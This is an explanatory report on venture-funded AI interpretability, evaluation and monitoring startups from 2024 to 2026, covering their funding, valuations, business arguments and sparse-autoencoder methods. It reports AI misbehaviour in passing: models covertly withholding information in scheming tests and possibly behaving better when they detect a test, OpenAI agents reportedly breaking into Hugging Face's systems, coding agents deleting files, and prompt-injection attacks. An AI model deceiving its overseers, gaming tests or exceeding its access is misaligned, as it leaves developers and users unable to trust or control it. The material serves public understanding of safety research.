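# Venture-funded interpretability and safety startups, 2024–2026, and whether they became a main source of AI safety's growth

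## What are AI safety startups, and how was this work paid for before them?

AI safety startups are for-profit companies that raise money from venture investors and sell ways of interpreting, testing or monitoring AI models. They became a recognisable group between 2024 and 2026. Until then, charities, universities and the AI developers themselves did nearly all of this work, and groups outside the developers relied mostly on grants from a few donors. The two best known startups are Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Apollo was a nonprofit until January 2026.

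In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company. That summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Assessors who work inside a developer like this for weeks or months, with access to internal models and records, are called embedded evaluators.

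Before there were AI safety startups, AI companies had already brought in outside researchers to measure what their models could do and to find loopholes that their own staff had missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR, Transluce and Apollo all began as nonprofits, while Goodfire began as a company with investors.

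### What the work consists of

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. The startups grew out of one concern within the field, that very capable systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend or escape human control. Getting a system to do what its makers and users intend is called alignment.

A modern AI model is a neural network containing billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by programmers writing rules. Reading those numbers does not explain why the model answers as it does. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network, with the aim of explaining or changing its behaviour. Researchers record the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. They may then train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a given property is present, such as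 the model stating something false. Or they may train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can then try to name the features.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it may look only at behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a set of evaluations that the company built with Apollo. Scheming means that a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers could not count secret aims directly, so they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this in controlled tests. Extra training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, though the researchers cautioned that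 a model may simply behave better when it recognises a test.

Red-teaming is less structured than evaluation. People or other models try any approach that might make a model misbehave, to find its faults before an attacker or customer does.

Most of this testing happens before a model goes into use. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing code and then running it, and it may take a harmful step late in a job that no tester foresaw. To catch such steps, agent monitoring software automatically reviews an agent's actions or internal signals and flags or stops unwanted actions.

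A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enough to cover the losses. The companies sell these shares in funding rounds, usually called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Unlike a grantmaker, who gets no shares and does not expect the money back, a venture investor expects to be repaid, normally when another company buys the startup or its shares go on sale to the public. Even a mission-aligned investor, a fund that picks companies for their expected effect on AI risk, invests for profit.

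Several companies in the field have become public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that is supposed to temper this. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' interests. A commenter on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* argued that any purpose-driven company should take this form from the start, so that investors know what the directors will consider. However, directors only have to weigh the purpose, and being a PBC doesn't show that a company is cautious. OpenAI became one in 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reports that the change was meant to make the company more appealing to investors.

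### Who paid until 2023

The sums were small. One estimate put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. Another put spending from just the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where money does the most good, at about $40 million in 2019. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, as the largest donor, with about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, came second with about $30 million.

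Open Philanthropy also supplied part of the money that other funders gave out. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme of safety research for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and young groups, got about 40% of its own money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2021 Open Philanthropy also gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group at Berkeley. The British government was a more independent funder, and in April 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models.

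Developers paid for their own safety teams, but estimates of the cost are largely guesswork. The overview multiplies an estimated number of safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a startup called Conjecture by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover computing, offices and other expenses. This gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is probably too low, since large developers spend far more on computing than a charity does.

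A tally of 2024 grants in the comments under the overview comes to $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 57%. The total excludes developers' spending on their own teams. A small independent research group's existence could therefore depend on one foundation's opinion of it.

The field had already lost a large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened a charity called the Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, by the overview's estimate, making it one of the field's largest funders. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund shut, and recipients had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August.

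Five new grantmaking bodies started after the beginning of 2023, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, but judging by the 2024 tally, they did little to reduce AI safety's dependence on Open Philanthropy. *Why AI safety should be for-profit*, an essay from 2026, lists the failure of projected donor money to arrive among its reasons for founding companies.

Venture funding for AI is far larger than grant funding for AI safety. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, estimates venture investment in AI at about $190 billion for 2025. It also cites an AI company, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in one round, more than all the safety grants tallied for 2024.

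### The first attempts to make it a business

A few founders went to investors before the boom. Of their companies, Conjecture, which Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started in London, had the broadest research ambitions. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that a company with products on the market could scale up investment quickly while leaving its researchers free, and that attracting more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission. The founders kept complete control. They planned to develop interpretability methods that would work on models with billions of parameters, and to publish nothing by default because they feared that some results could be dangerous if misused.

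Conjecture's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed seven months later. Taking investment rather than grants still left the company exposed to the field's riskiest donor, but it meant he was one of several backers. Conjecture eventually raised about $25 million in all. By December 2024 it was promoting a roadmap for what it called "Cognitive Software".

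Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a benefit corporation in Oxford that launched in February 2022, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. Fortune (2023) reports that they met at a talk Armstrong gave on why an AI will misjudge what people want if it only has data about their behaviour. Gorman later said they formed a company because of a conversation they kept having, in which she would ask how alignment research was going to get into real systems, he would answer that DeepMind and OpenAI would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else.

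It was less clear what Aligned AI would sell. Armstrong (2022), in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, proposed to start with "alignment as a service" for limited systems, using value extrapolation, which extends what people want in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. He expected companies to pay for algorithms that become cautious and ask for guidance when a situation is ambiguous. One reader asked which systems he could already align, and at what price, and was referred to his co-founder. Another thought the company would sell more if it bundled alignment with the privacy and bias checks that businesses were already buying. In a question session two weeks after the launch, Armstrong said the larger aim was to get solutions to whoever was building powerful AI, a goal that would suit a research institute as much as a business.

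Lakera, a Zurich company that David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded in 2021, had an easier pitch. A bank can want protection from attacks on its AI models without holding any view about superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023) reports that Lakera launched publicly in October 2023 with $10 million from a group of investors and a cloud service that detects malicious prompts. The service guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model into leaking confidential data or taking unauthorised actions. Haber told Fortune (2024) that businesses were connecting off-the-shelf models to sensitive data, and that their security teams faced completely new challenges.

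### Apollo's misgivings in 2023

Apollo Research began on grants. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, and Tallinn's fund gave $882,000 the same year. When Apollo's founders announced the organisation, they said they were $1.4 million short for the first year and could make good use of another $7 million to $10 million. They planned to combine behavioural tests for deception with interpretability. They thought interpretability did not yet work well enough on the strongest models, but expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test that looked only at behaviour.

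They had not settled on a legal form. They wrote that whether they became a company would depend on how much philanthropic money they could get and whether there was a product that both sold and made AI safer. They listed auditing, red-teaming services and interpretability tools as possible products, which were close to what safety startups were selling three years later. They were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path", and said that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything. If they took investment, they would choose investors who shared their goals and make sure they had no legal obligation to maximise profit.

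In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), citing quickly growing market demand for its research and evaluations. Its 2023 statement had described commercial revenue partly as a fallback for when donations ran short, but by 2026 the founders were describing customer demand as a reason in itself. Their earlier warning about incentives still applies to the new arrangement.

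Luthien, a much less known group than Apollo, also changed from a nonprofit to a PBC that year. Its founder complained that grant cycles move slower than the market, and wrote that the startup programme Luthien had joined accepted only for-profits and that the US tax authority had still not ruled on whether donations to the group were tax-deductible.

### Four kinds of company

Safety businesses can be sorted into four kinds by what the customer receives. This is simpler than BlueDot Impact's method, which sorts possible safety businesses by where they sit between the model's developer and its final user.

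Interpretability companies sell ways to look inside a model and act on what they find. Goodfire is the main example. Its work at OpenAI, monitoring models for faults during training, is typical of what a developer might want from it. Conjecture planned similar research in 2022, but without a buyer in mind.

Evaluation and red-teaming companies sell findings about how a model behaves. Apollo's tests for scheming are one example. The customer is often the developer of the model being tested, which is awkward for a tester who wants people to trust the results.

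Agent-monitoring companies sell software that runs for as long as the agent does, so customers may pay monthly instead of once per model. Apollo Research has also moved into this business, advertising Watcher, a tool that catches dangerous behaviour by coding agents before it turns into an incident. Luthien gave the fast spread of coding agents as its reason to ship products quickly.

Insurance and certification is the least developed of the four. BlueDot Impact suggests model audits, certificates and insurance with terms linked to safety as openings for founders, but names no firm that offers them. An insurer that charges less to customers who adopt a given safeguard has a reason to find out which safeguards work, and can spread them through an industry. The closest existing business may be Credo AI. NeuronFeed's *AI Safety*, a startup directory, describes it as one of the vendors that sell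 the documentation and audit trail while the customer remains legally accountable. These records help a firm show what it did, but they don't certify that a model is safe or provide a payout if it fails.

### Where the boundary runs

Safety startups are hardest to distinguish from AI security companies, whose main business is protecting firms from attacks on or through their AI tools. Lakera is a security company and describes itself as one. Security companies guard against outsiders, such as someone who tricks a model with a prompt injection, while safety startups like Apollo test whether the model would work against its developers with no attacker involved. Their products can still be nearly the same, because a program that reads an agent's actions and blocks harmful ones is useful in both cases.

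People who encourage founders often do not separate safety from security. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons, puts tests for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity under one heading, safety in deployment. One reader of the BlueDot essay advised safety founders to start with security, since large companies already fear that problem and pay to address it. This is sensible business advice, but it means that a company's label may reflect what customers were ready to buy more than what its founders worry about.

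Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic, which build models themselves, are not safety startups by the definition at the start of this section. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, aims to build a very capable system and does not offer to inspect, test or monitor anyone else's. It has no product yet, according to NeuronFeed. Anthropic is a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) with a large safety programme. *AI Safety*, from the market research vendor New Market Pitch, nevertheless treats the two as the obvious leaders among AI safety startups.

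Funding totals for AI safety startups depend heavily on which companies are counted. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts a little over $817 million across 33 deals between early 2025 and early 2026. That figure includes security platforms but must leave out Anthropic, which announced a $30 billion round in February 2026. NeuronFeed's list of recent AI safety rounds includes Anthropic and adds up to about $96 billion. Without Anthropic and a company called Recursive Superintelligence, that total falls to about $40 million.

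## Who invested in these companies, how much, and why?

General venture firms led nearly all of the large rounds, and mission-aligned investors mostly invested alongside them. More than half of the funding that the companies below disclosed went to AI security companies.

### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

Goodfire raised $207 million in under eighteen months. Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024) announced the first $7 million in August 2024. It described a public benefit corporation that would sell developers tools for understanding and editing their models, and that hoped to reduce catastrophic risks by doing so. Eight months later, Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round to fund more research and Ember, the company's interpretability platform, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and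 Designing AI* reports a third round of $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the same figures on 5 February 2026.

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million as a single sum, but Calcalist reports two rounds a few weeks apart: $30 million from Sequoia, then about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint Ventures and others. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal, also describes a seed round and a Series A. In *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, Brandom (2025) cites an unnamed source close to the deal who put the valuation at $450 million.

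Alice's valuation is less certain, though the $140 million it raised is undisputed. The company, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now tries to break AI models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before they go on sale. Its August 2026 announcement gave no valuation. Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that chief executive Noam Schwartz told Bloomberg the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, while Israeli outlets put it at $700 million to $800 million.

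The other rounds were smaller. White Circle, based in Paris, makes software that checks what goes into and comes out of a customer's AI models. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) lists senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face among the company's backers. They invested personally rather than on behalf of their employers. Gray Swan grew out of safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, but *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) presents it as a security company. Apollo Research announced a seed round without giving its size, but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take.

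| Date | Company | Sum | Lead investor | Stated purpose | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Goodfire | $7M (seed) | Lightspeed | Hire engineers and researchers; improve its technology | Interpretability | Deng |
| Apr 2025 | Goodfire | $50M (Series A) | Menlo Ventures | Expand research; develop Ember with customers | Interpretability | Goodfire |
| Sep 2025 | Irregular | $80M (seed and Series A) | Sequoia, Redpoint | Build tests and defences for the most advanced models | AI security | Irregular |
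| Jan 2026 | Apollo Research | Not disclosed (seed) | 50Y | Build products, starting with agent monitoring | Evaluation and monitoring | Apollo Research |
| Feb 2026 | Goodfire | $150M (Series B) | B Capital | Improve its platform; fund interpretability research | Interpretability | SiliconANGLE |
| May 2026 | White Circle | $11M (seed) | None named | Hire, develop the product, find customers in the US and Europe | Monitoring | Nolan |
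| May 2026 | Gray Swan | $40M (Series A) | Wing, Madrona | Expand its product for businesses | AI security | Link |
| Aug 2026 | Alice | $140M | Apax Digital | Stress-test AI models | AI security | Dina |

The disclosed sums add up to $478 million. Irregular, Gray Swan and Alice took $260 million of that, or 54%, and Goodfire took 43%.

The security label fits Irregular least well. It tests whether a model can evade antivirus software or mount an attack by itself, which is close to the dangerous-capability evaluations that safety researchers run. OpenAI cites these tests in the safety reports it publishes with new models. Alice also does red-teaming for developers, but its business customers use it to find data leaks and compliance gaps, which is ordinary security work.

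### What the general investors expected

The venture firms mostly described a market for tools. In Goodfire's seed announcement, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed called interpretability a basic component that developers would build on, and said his firm was backing Goodfire to lead that part of the industry. He didn't mention catastrophic risk, although Goodfire included addressing it in its purpose in the same announcement.

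Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who led the Series A and joined Goodfire's board, came closer to a safety argument. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), he compared today's AI to a plane whose autopilot nobody understands, and predicted that people would not tolerate such systems once they were everywhere. So far, buyers' behavior has not matched this prediction. Ten months later, Goodfire itself complained that models whose decisions remain opaque were already writing production code and working inside the military. Das may still be right about hospitals and banks, which have to justify their decisions.

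Gray Swan's investors had a more immediate reason to invest. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* argues that businesses want to use AI agents but will confine them to small projects until they are secure. If so, companies that sell this security will earn a share of the spending on agents that it makes possible. Sequoia's Shaun Maguire was looking further ahead when he backed Irregular, saying that the real threats to AI security had yet to emerge.

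Some investors are companies with products of their own. Salesforce's venture arm joined Goodfire's Series B, and Snowflake's and Samsung's joined Gray Swan's Series A. Dina, citing Bloomberg and the Israeli press, notes that the security company SentinelOne now owns part of Alice, which sells to the same buyers as SentinelOne. These companies may want an early look at the technology, or a supplier they can influence, as much as a return on their shares.

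### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's Series A, according to AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cites a report by The Information that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup.

Sources disagree on how Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A. Menlo Ventures describes it as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, and says that the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme that Anthropic and Menlo launched together, had already backed Goodfire's seed round. AIM Research says the Series A money came through the fund. Menlo's account is more likely to be right, since Menlo helps to run the fund and led the Series A.

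Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of Goodfire's $50 million round, far too little to control the company. Its main value to Goodfire was probably the endorsement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's internal mechanisms) was among the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he called a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. That would be a reason to invest even if the shares never made a profit. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, though its list ends with "and others".

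### Mission-aligned funds and donors' money

Juniper Ventures invested in Goodfire's seed round and Series B. It also joined Apollo Research's seed round, alongside Macroscopic Ventures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). These investors accepted an unusual board, in which Apollo reserves one of three seats, and a second once the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

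Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, founded SAIF, whose investments show how broadly a mission-aligned investor can interpret the mission. By late 2025, according to Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety*, they included Lucid Computing, which proves where in the world an AI model is running; Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against digital attacks; and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents and so belongs to the least developed of the four kinds of safety business. Ralston writes that investors in safety startups are "chasing returns", and that whatever they do for the adoption of AI is a side effect.

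Apollo's announcement names its investors but not how much they invested or where their money came from. Donors' money is easier to trace, and it reached Apollo through the research that preceded the company. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed a start-up grant in June 2023. The two grants and $882,000 from Jaan Tallinn's fund total about $4.6 million in charitable money.

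When Apollo became a company, it had to pay for what those grants had produced. It hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought the part it wanted at that price. The charity plans to spend what remains of the money on its original purposes, for example by supporting research on evaluations or scheming. If the valuation was fair, donors did not simply hand their research to shareholders, but outsiders cannot check whether it was fair because Apollo has not published the price.

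Apollo raised its seed round to build products, and it expects donors to keep funding part of its research and governance work.

### What a $1.25 billion valuation requires

A valuation can include the new money (post-money) or leave it out (pre-money). Goodfire did not specify which it meant. Work-Bench, an earlier investor, wrote in Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* that the round was "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B", which suggests post-money. In that case the new investors bought

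$150 million ÷ $1.25 billion = 12% of the company.

If the figure was pre-money, the company was worth $1.4 billion after the round and they bought about 10.7%.

Suppose the investors want ten times their money, or $1.5 billion. Their 12% stake would be worth that if Goodfire were worth $12.5 billion. It will probably shrink, though, because each later round creates new shares. If Goodfire sells another 12% in each of two later rounds, their stake falls to about 9.3%, and the company has to be worth about $16 billion.

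Venture investors seek tenfold returns to make up for the companies that fail. If a fund puts equal sums into ten companies and nine fail completely, the tenth has to return ten times its investment for the fund to break even. Series B investors may accept less because a company at that stage has survived the riskiest period. For them to triple their money, the company would have to be worth $3.75 billion, before accounting for dilution.

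Buyers usually value software companies at a multiple of annual revenue. At ten times revenue, a $12.5 billion company needs sales of $1.25 billion a year. At twenty times, which buyers pay only for fast growth, it needs $625 million, or $12.5 million a year from each of fifty customers. Goodfire had said at its Series B that it was taking on "a few select design partners".

Menlo Ventures cites the annual revenue of the previous company run by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, a little over $10 million, as evidence that he can build a business. By comparison, Irregular had reached "millions" in annual revenue when its investors valued it at $450 million. If that means less than $10 million, they paid more than 45 times revenue. Multiples like this are common in an AI boom but usually fall when growth slows, so the company has to increase its revenue enough to justify the valuation before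 investors lose patience.

There are too few frontier developers to supply such sums alone unless each spends heavily on outside interpretability, so a company in Goodfire's position has to sell well beyond the people who worry about losing control of AI. Ralston puts the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion. The $1.25 billion target is about 0.4% of that, which isn't absurd, but reaching it would require ordinary large businesses to buy interpretability.

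### Venture money compared with grants

Advocates of for-profit safety often begin by comparing investment in AI with funding for AI safety. Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, published around the start of 2024, puts the first at more than $67 billion a year and the second at $250 million. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include plenty of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and Apart agreed.

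A fairer comparison uses only venture money that went to safety companies. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million between January and May 2026. The 2024 grants tallied earlier came to $111.2 million, so on these figures venture investors put in more than three times as much as donors that year. Grants would have had to grow more than fivefold in 2025 to match that year's venture funding.

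But that result depends mostly on the vendor's definition. Nine deals make up the 2026 figure, and two of them, LMArena ($150 million) and WitnessAI ($58 million), account for almost half. LMArena ranks chatbots by asking people which answer they prefer, which is a kind of testing but has little to do with dangerous behaviour. The nine also leave out White Circle and Gray Swan, which both announced rounds in May. The vendor records no 2024 funding for "model robustness", the category in which it later places Goodfire, although Goodfire raised its seed round that August. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it has reason to present a large and growing market.

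On the strictest count, the comparison for 2024 reverses. Grants were sixteen times larger than Goodfire's $7 million round, the only one that year in the table above.

A second problem is that companies spend a round over several years, often two or three, while most grants have to be renewed or replaced to keep the same people employed. Comparing Goodfire's $150 million round with one year of grants therefore makes the company look about three times as large as it is. To correct for this, the next table spreads each round over an assumed three years and gives the yearly spending that all the rounds since 2024 could support in 2026.

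| Companies counted | Raised since 2024 | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire and White Circle | $218M | about $73M |
| Goodfire, White Circle, Irregular, Gray Swan and Alice | $478M | about $159M |
| All companies counted by New Market Pitch, to May 2026 | $1.43B | about $478M |
| *For comparison: grants tallied for 2024* | | *$111M* |

If the rounds last only two years, the company figures rise by half, and the first row comes to $109 million, about level with the 2024 grants. The comparison could still be off in either direction. Some grants also run for several years, such as the five-year one to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk cover governance as well as technical research, so less than $111 million went to technical work. The companies' money also pays for salespeople and for products that safety researchers would not count as research.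 The first two rows exclude Apollo's undisclosed round.

On the strict count, by 2026 venture money for companies that study and monitor models had become comparable to what donors gave the whole field in 2024, and most of it had gone to one company. Venture money is several times larger than those grants only if security and general testing count as AI safety.

### The published case for companies

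Some of the people who argued for safety startups went on to found or fund them. Ho (2023) made the case in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* in December 2023, eight months before Goodfire announced its seed round. In the 2024 essay *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, staff of the consultancy AE Studio thank Ho for his feedback and invite investors to ask about deals. Ralston runs a fund. Lysander Mawby, who wrote BlueDot's essay with Josh Landes, was building a safety company. Having a stake doesn't make them wrong, but their essays are partly pitches, so a useful test is how they handle the objections.

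One of Mawby and Landes's main arguments is that a company with a strong business case can go to another investor if one loses interest. This is a good answer to the field's old dependence on Open Philanthropy, but it depends heavily on the business case. In New Market Pitch's count for early 2026, the three largest rounds took 81.5% of the money, and companies that had raised before took about 91%. A new company may find venture money as hard to get as a grant, with worse terms if it has to give up control.

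AE Studio's authors also argue that companies get better feedback than researchers on grants. People buy a product because they want it, while researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem because they only have to persuade grantmakers and each other. *Why AI safety should be for-profit*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, repeats the point and then quotes a reply from Kat Woods, a founder of charities. She argues that customers usually care about their own lives rather than about improving the world, so they may give a company rapid feedback in the wrong direction. AE Studio's authors partly concede this in a footnote, saying that pleasing customers puts a layer between founders and their true goal. They also worry that companies will build methods that work on today's models and fail on stronger ones, but they hope researchers will be able to detect the failure when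 it happens.

The April 2026 essay offers more evidence than the others. Its author argues that AI companies act on safety when unsafe products start to cost them money, and cites recent cases. xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, and the company restricted image generation only after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued over teenagers' suicides. The author expects AI safety to follow cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry as breaches became expensive. Ralston draws the same parallel.

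These cases had victims who could sue and officials who could investigate. If a model secretly works against its developers, there may be no plaintiff until very late, and customers have little reason to pay for protection against a harm that would fall mostly on other people. Ralston acknowledges that the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are unlikely to be solved by purely profit-driven efforts and need public money and international cooperation. Those dangers make up most of what AI safety research was originally concerned with.

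Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, claims in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that some tools both make advanced AI meaningfully safer and turn a profit. He limits the claim to systems able to do research projects that would take an expert six months or more, and considers it less clear for superintelligence. Monitoring coding agents is the obvious example, because a product bought to stop an agent deleting files today may also catch a scheming agent later, though sales cannot show whether it would. The April 2026 essay also quotes Hobbhahn's fear that founders on this path find it very easy to rationalise each commercial decision as they make it.

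Mawby and Landes also make an argument that depends less on customers' motives. Most AI runs outside the companies that train it, so they compare relying only on frontier developers for safety to relying only on banks to prevent fraud, when card networks and payment processors can stop it too. And governments can sensibly require a safety tool only once companies can buy it.

Critics also worry that safety companies will speed up AI itself. AE Studio replies that far more people already work on making AI more capable, so any extra push would be negligible. In its survey, about 70% of alignment researchers disagreed with ruling out alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This shows that many alignment researchers accept such work, but they have an interest in the answer, and the survey doesn't measure how much harm the work does. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of BlueDot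 Impact's essay, one person replying to a critic called Anthropic the clearest case of a safety company that ended up accelerating the field, but found too few other examples to call it a pattern.

### The barriers that founders face

*Why building ventures in AI Safety is particularly challenging*, an essay from before the boom, explains why so few people had tried to start AI safety companies. Backers who care about impact want a detailed plan for achieving it before a founder has tested anything. Safety nonprofits make poor customers because they have small budgets and buy slowly. The market is small, founders have few other ideas to switch to when the first one fails, and few people both understand the field and want to run a company.

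Several of these barriers have since weakened. Tom McGrath, who helped start DeepMind's interpretability team, co-founded Goodfire, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's, joined the company. The companies in the table sell to frontier developers and ordinary businesses rather than nonprofits, which gives them customers with money but makes them depend on what those customers want.

Apart Research favours safety companies but warns founders about this. It advises them to take investment late, write the company's bylaws and investor agreements heavily in the founders' favour, and avoid rapid growth until they have reached about $1 million in annual recurring revenue and aligned the company's financial incentives with safety. Goodfire went from a seed round to a $1.25 billion valuation in a year and a half, which left little room to take investment late.

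Market size remains the hardest barrier. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* argues that, outside cybersecurity and evaluations, it is not easy to find a big enough market while working on important safety problems. Most of the money in the table went to those two areas, which fits the argument. Goodfire is the large exception. Its Series B announcement is mostly about better-behaved models and biological discovery, with one short, general section on alignment.

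## What does an interpretability company sell?

Goodfire sells software and expert help for examining a customer's AI model and changing how it behaves. Its main product has changed several times since 2024, partly because some of the methods it began with worked less well on practical tasks than researchers had hoped. The first version let developers find and adjust concepts inside an existing model. Later versions used a model's internal signals, first to detect bad behaviour while the model ran and then to train it.

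### Finding and steering features

Goodfire launched its early product, Ember, in December 2024. Contrary Research describes it as a hosted service for steering features in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Goodfire found the features with sparse autoencoders.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that a single neuron seldom stands for a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, so anyone who looks at one neuron alone sees a mix of unrelated concepts. Using combinations also lets a network hold far more concepts than it has neurons. Three neurons give only three pairs, but the 512 neurons of the small model that Anthropic studied in 2023 give 130,816.

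A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It takes x, the list of activations that the model computes for one word, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a long catalogue:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x. Each f is the strength of that feature for this particular word, which is either zero or positive, and c is a constant. Training sets the directions, along with the small network that computes the strengths, so as to make the following total as small as possible:

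‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term grows when the sum rebuilds the activations badly, and the second grows when it uses many or strong features. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too high, the rebuilt activations lose information. If it is too low, so many features switch on for every word that naming them explains little.

The autoencoder learns features without a preset list of concepts. A person or another AI model then names a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A developer can steer the model by adding some amount α of the feature's direction d to the activations x, so that x becomes x + αd. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, lists a live demonstration in which Goodfire's staff steered Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, by switching a "Gen-Z slang" feature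 on and off.

Steering of this kind makes a good demonstration, but the feature names were unreliable. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams who mapped the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical link to God. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods when researchers tried to use them for practical jobs such as lie detection. Latent Space notes that classifiers built on autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. One likely reason is that a classifier that uses only the features loses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, which is the difference between x and x̂.

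Goodfire has since looked for better ways to divide up a network. Its block-sparse featurizers represent each concept as a small group of directions, rather than the single direction a typical autoencoder uses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's technical chief Dan Balsam, gives the example of a rabbit in a vision model, with the ears in one part of the group and the face in another.

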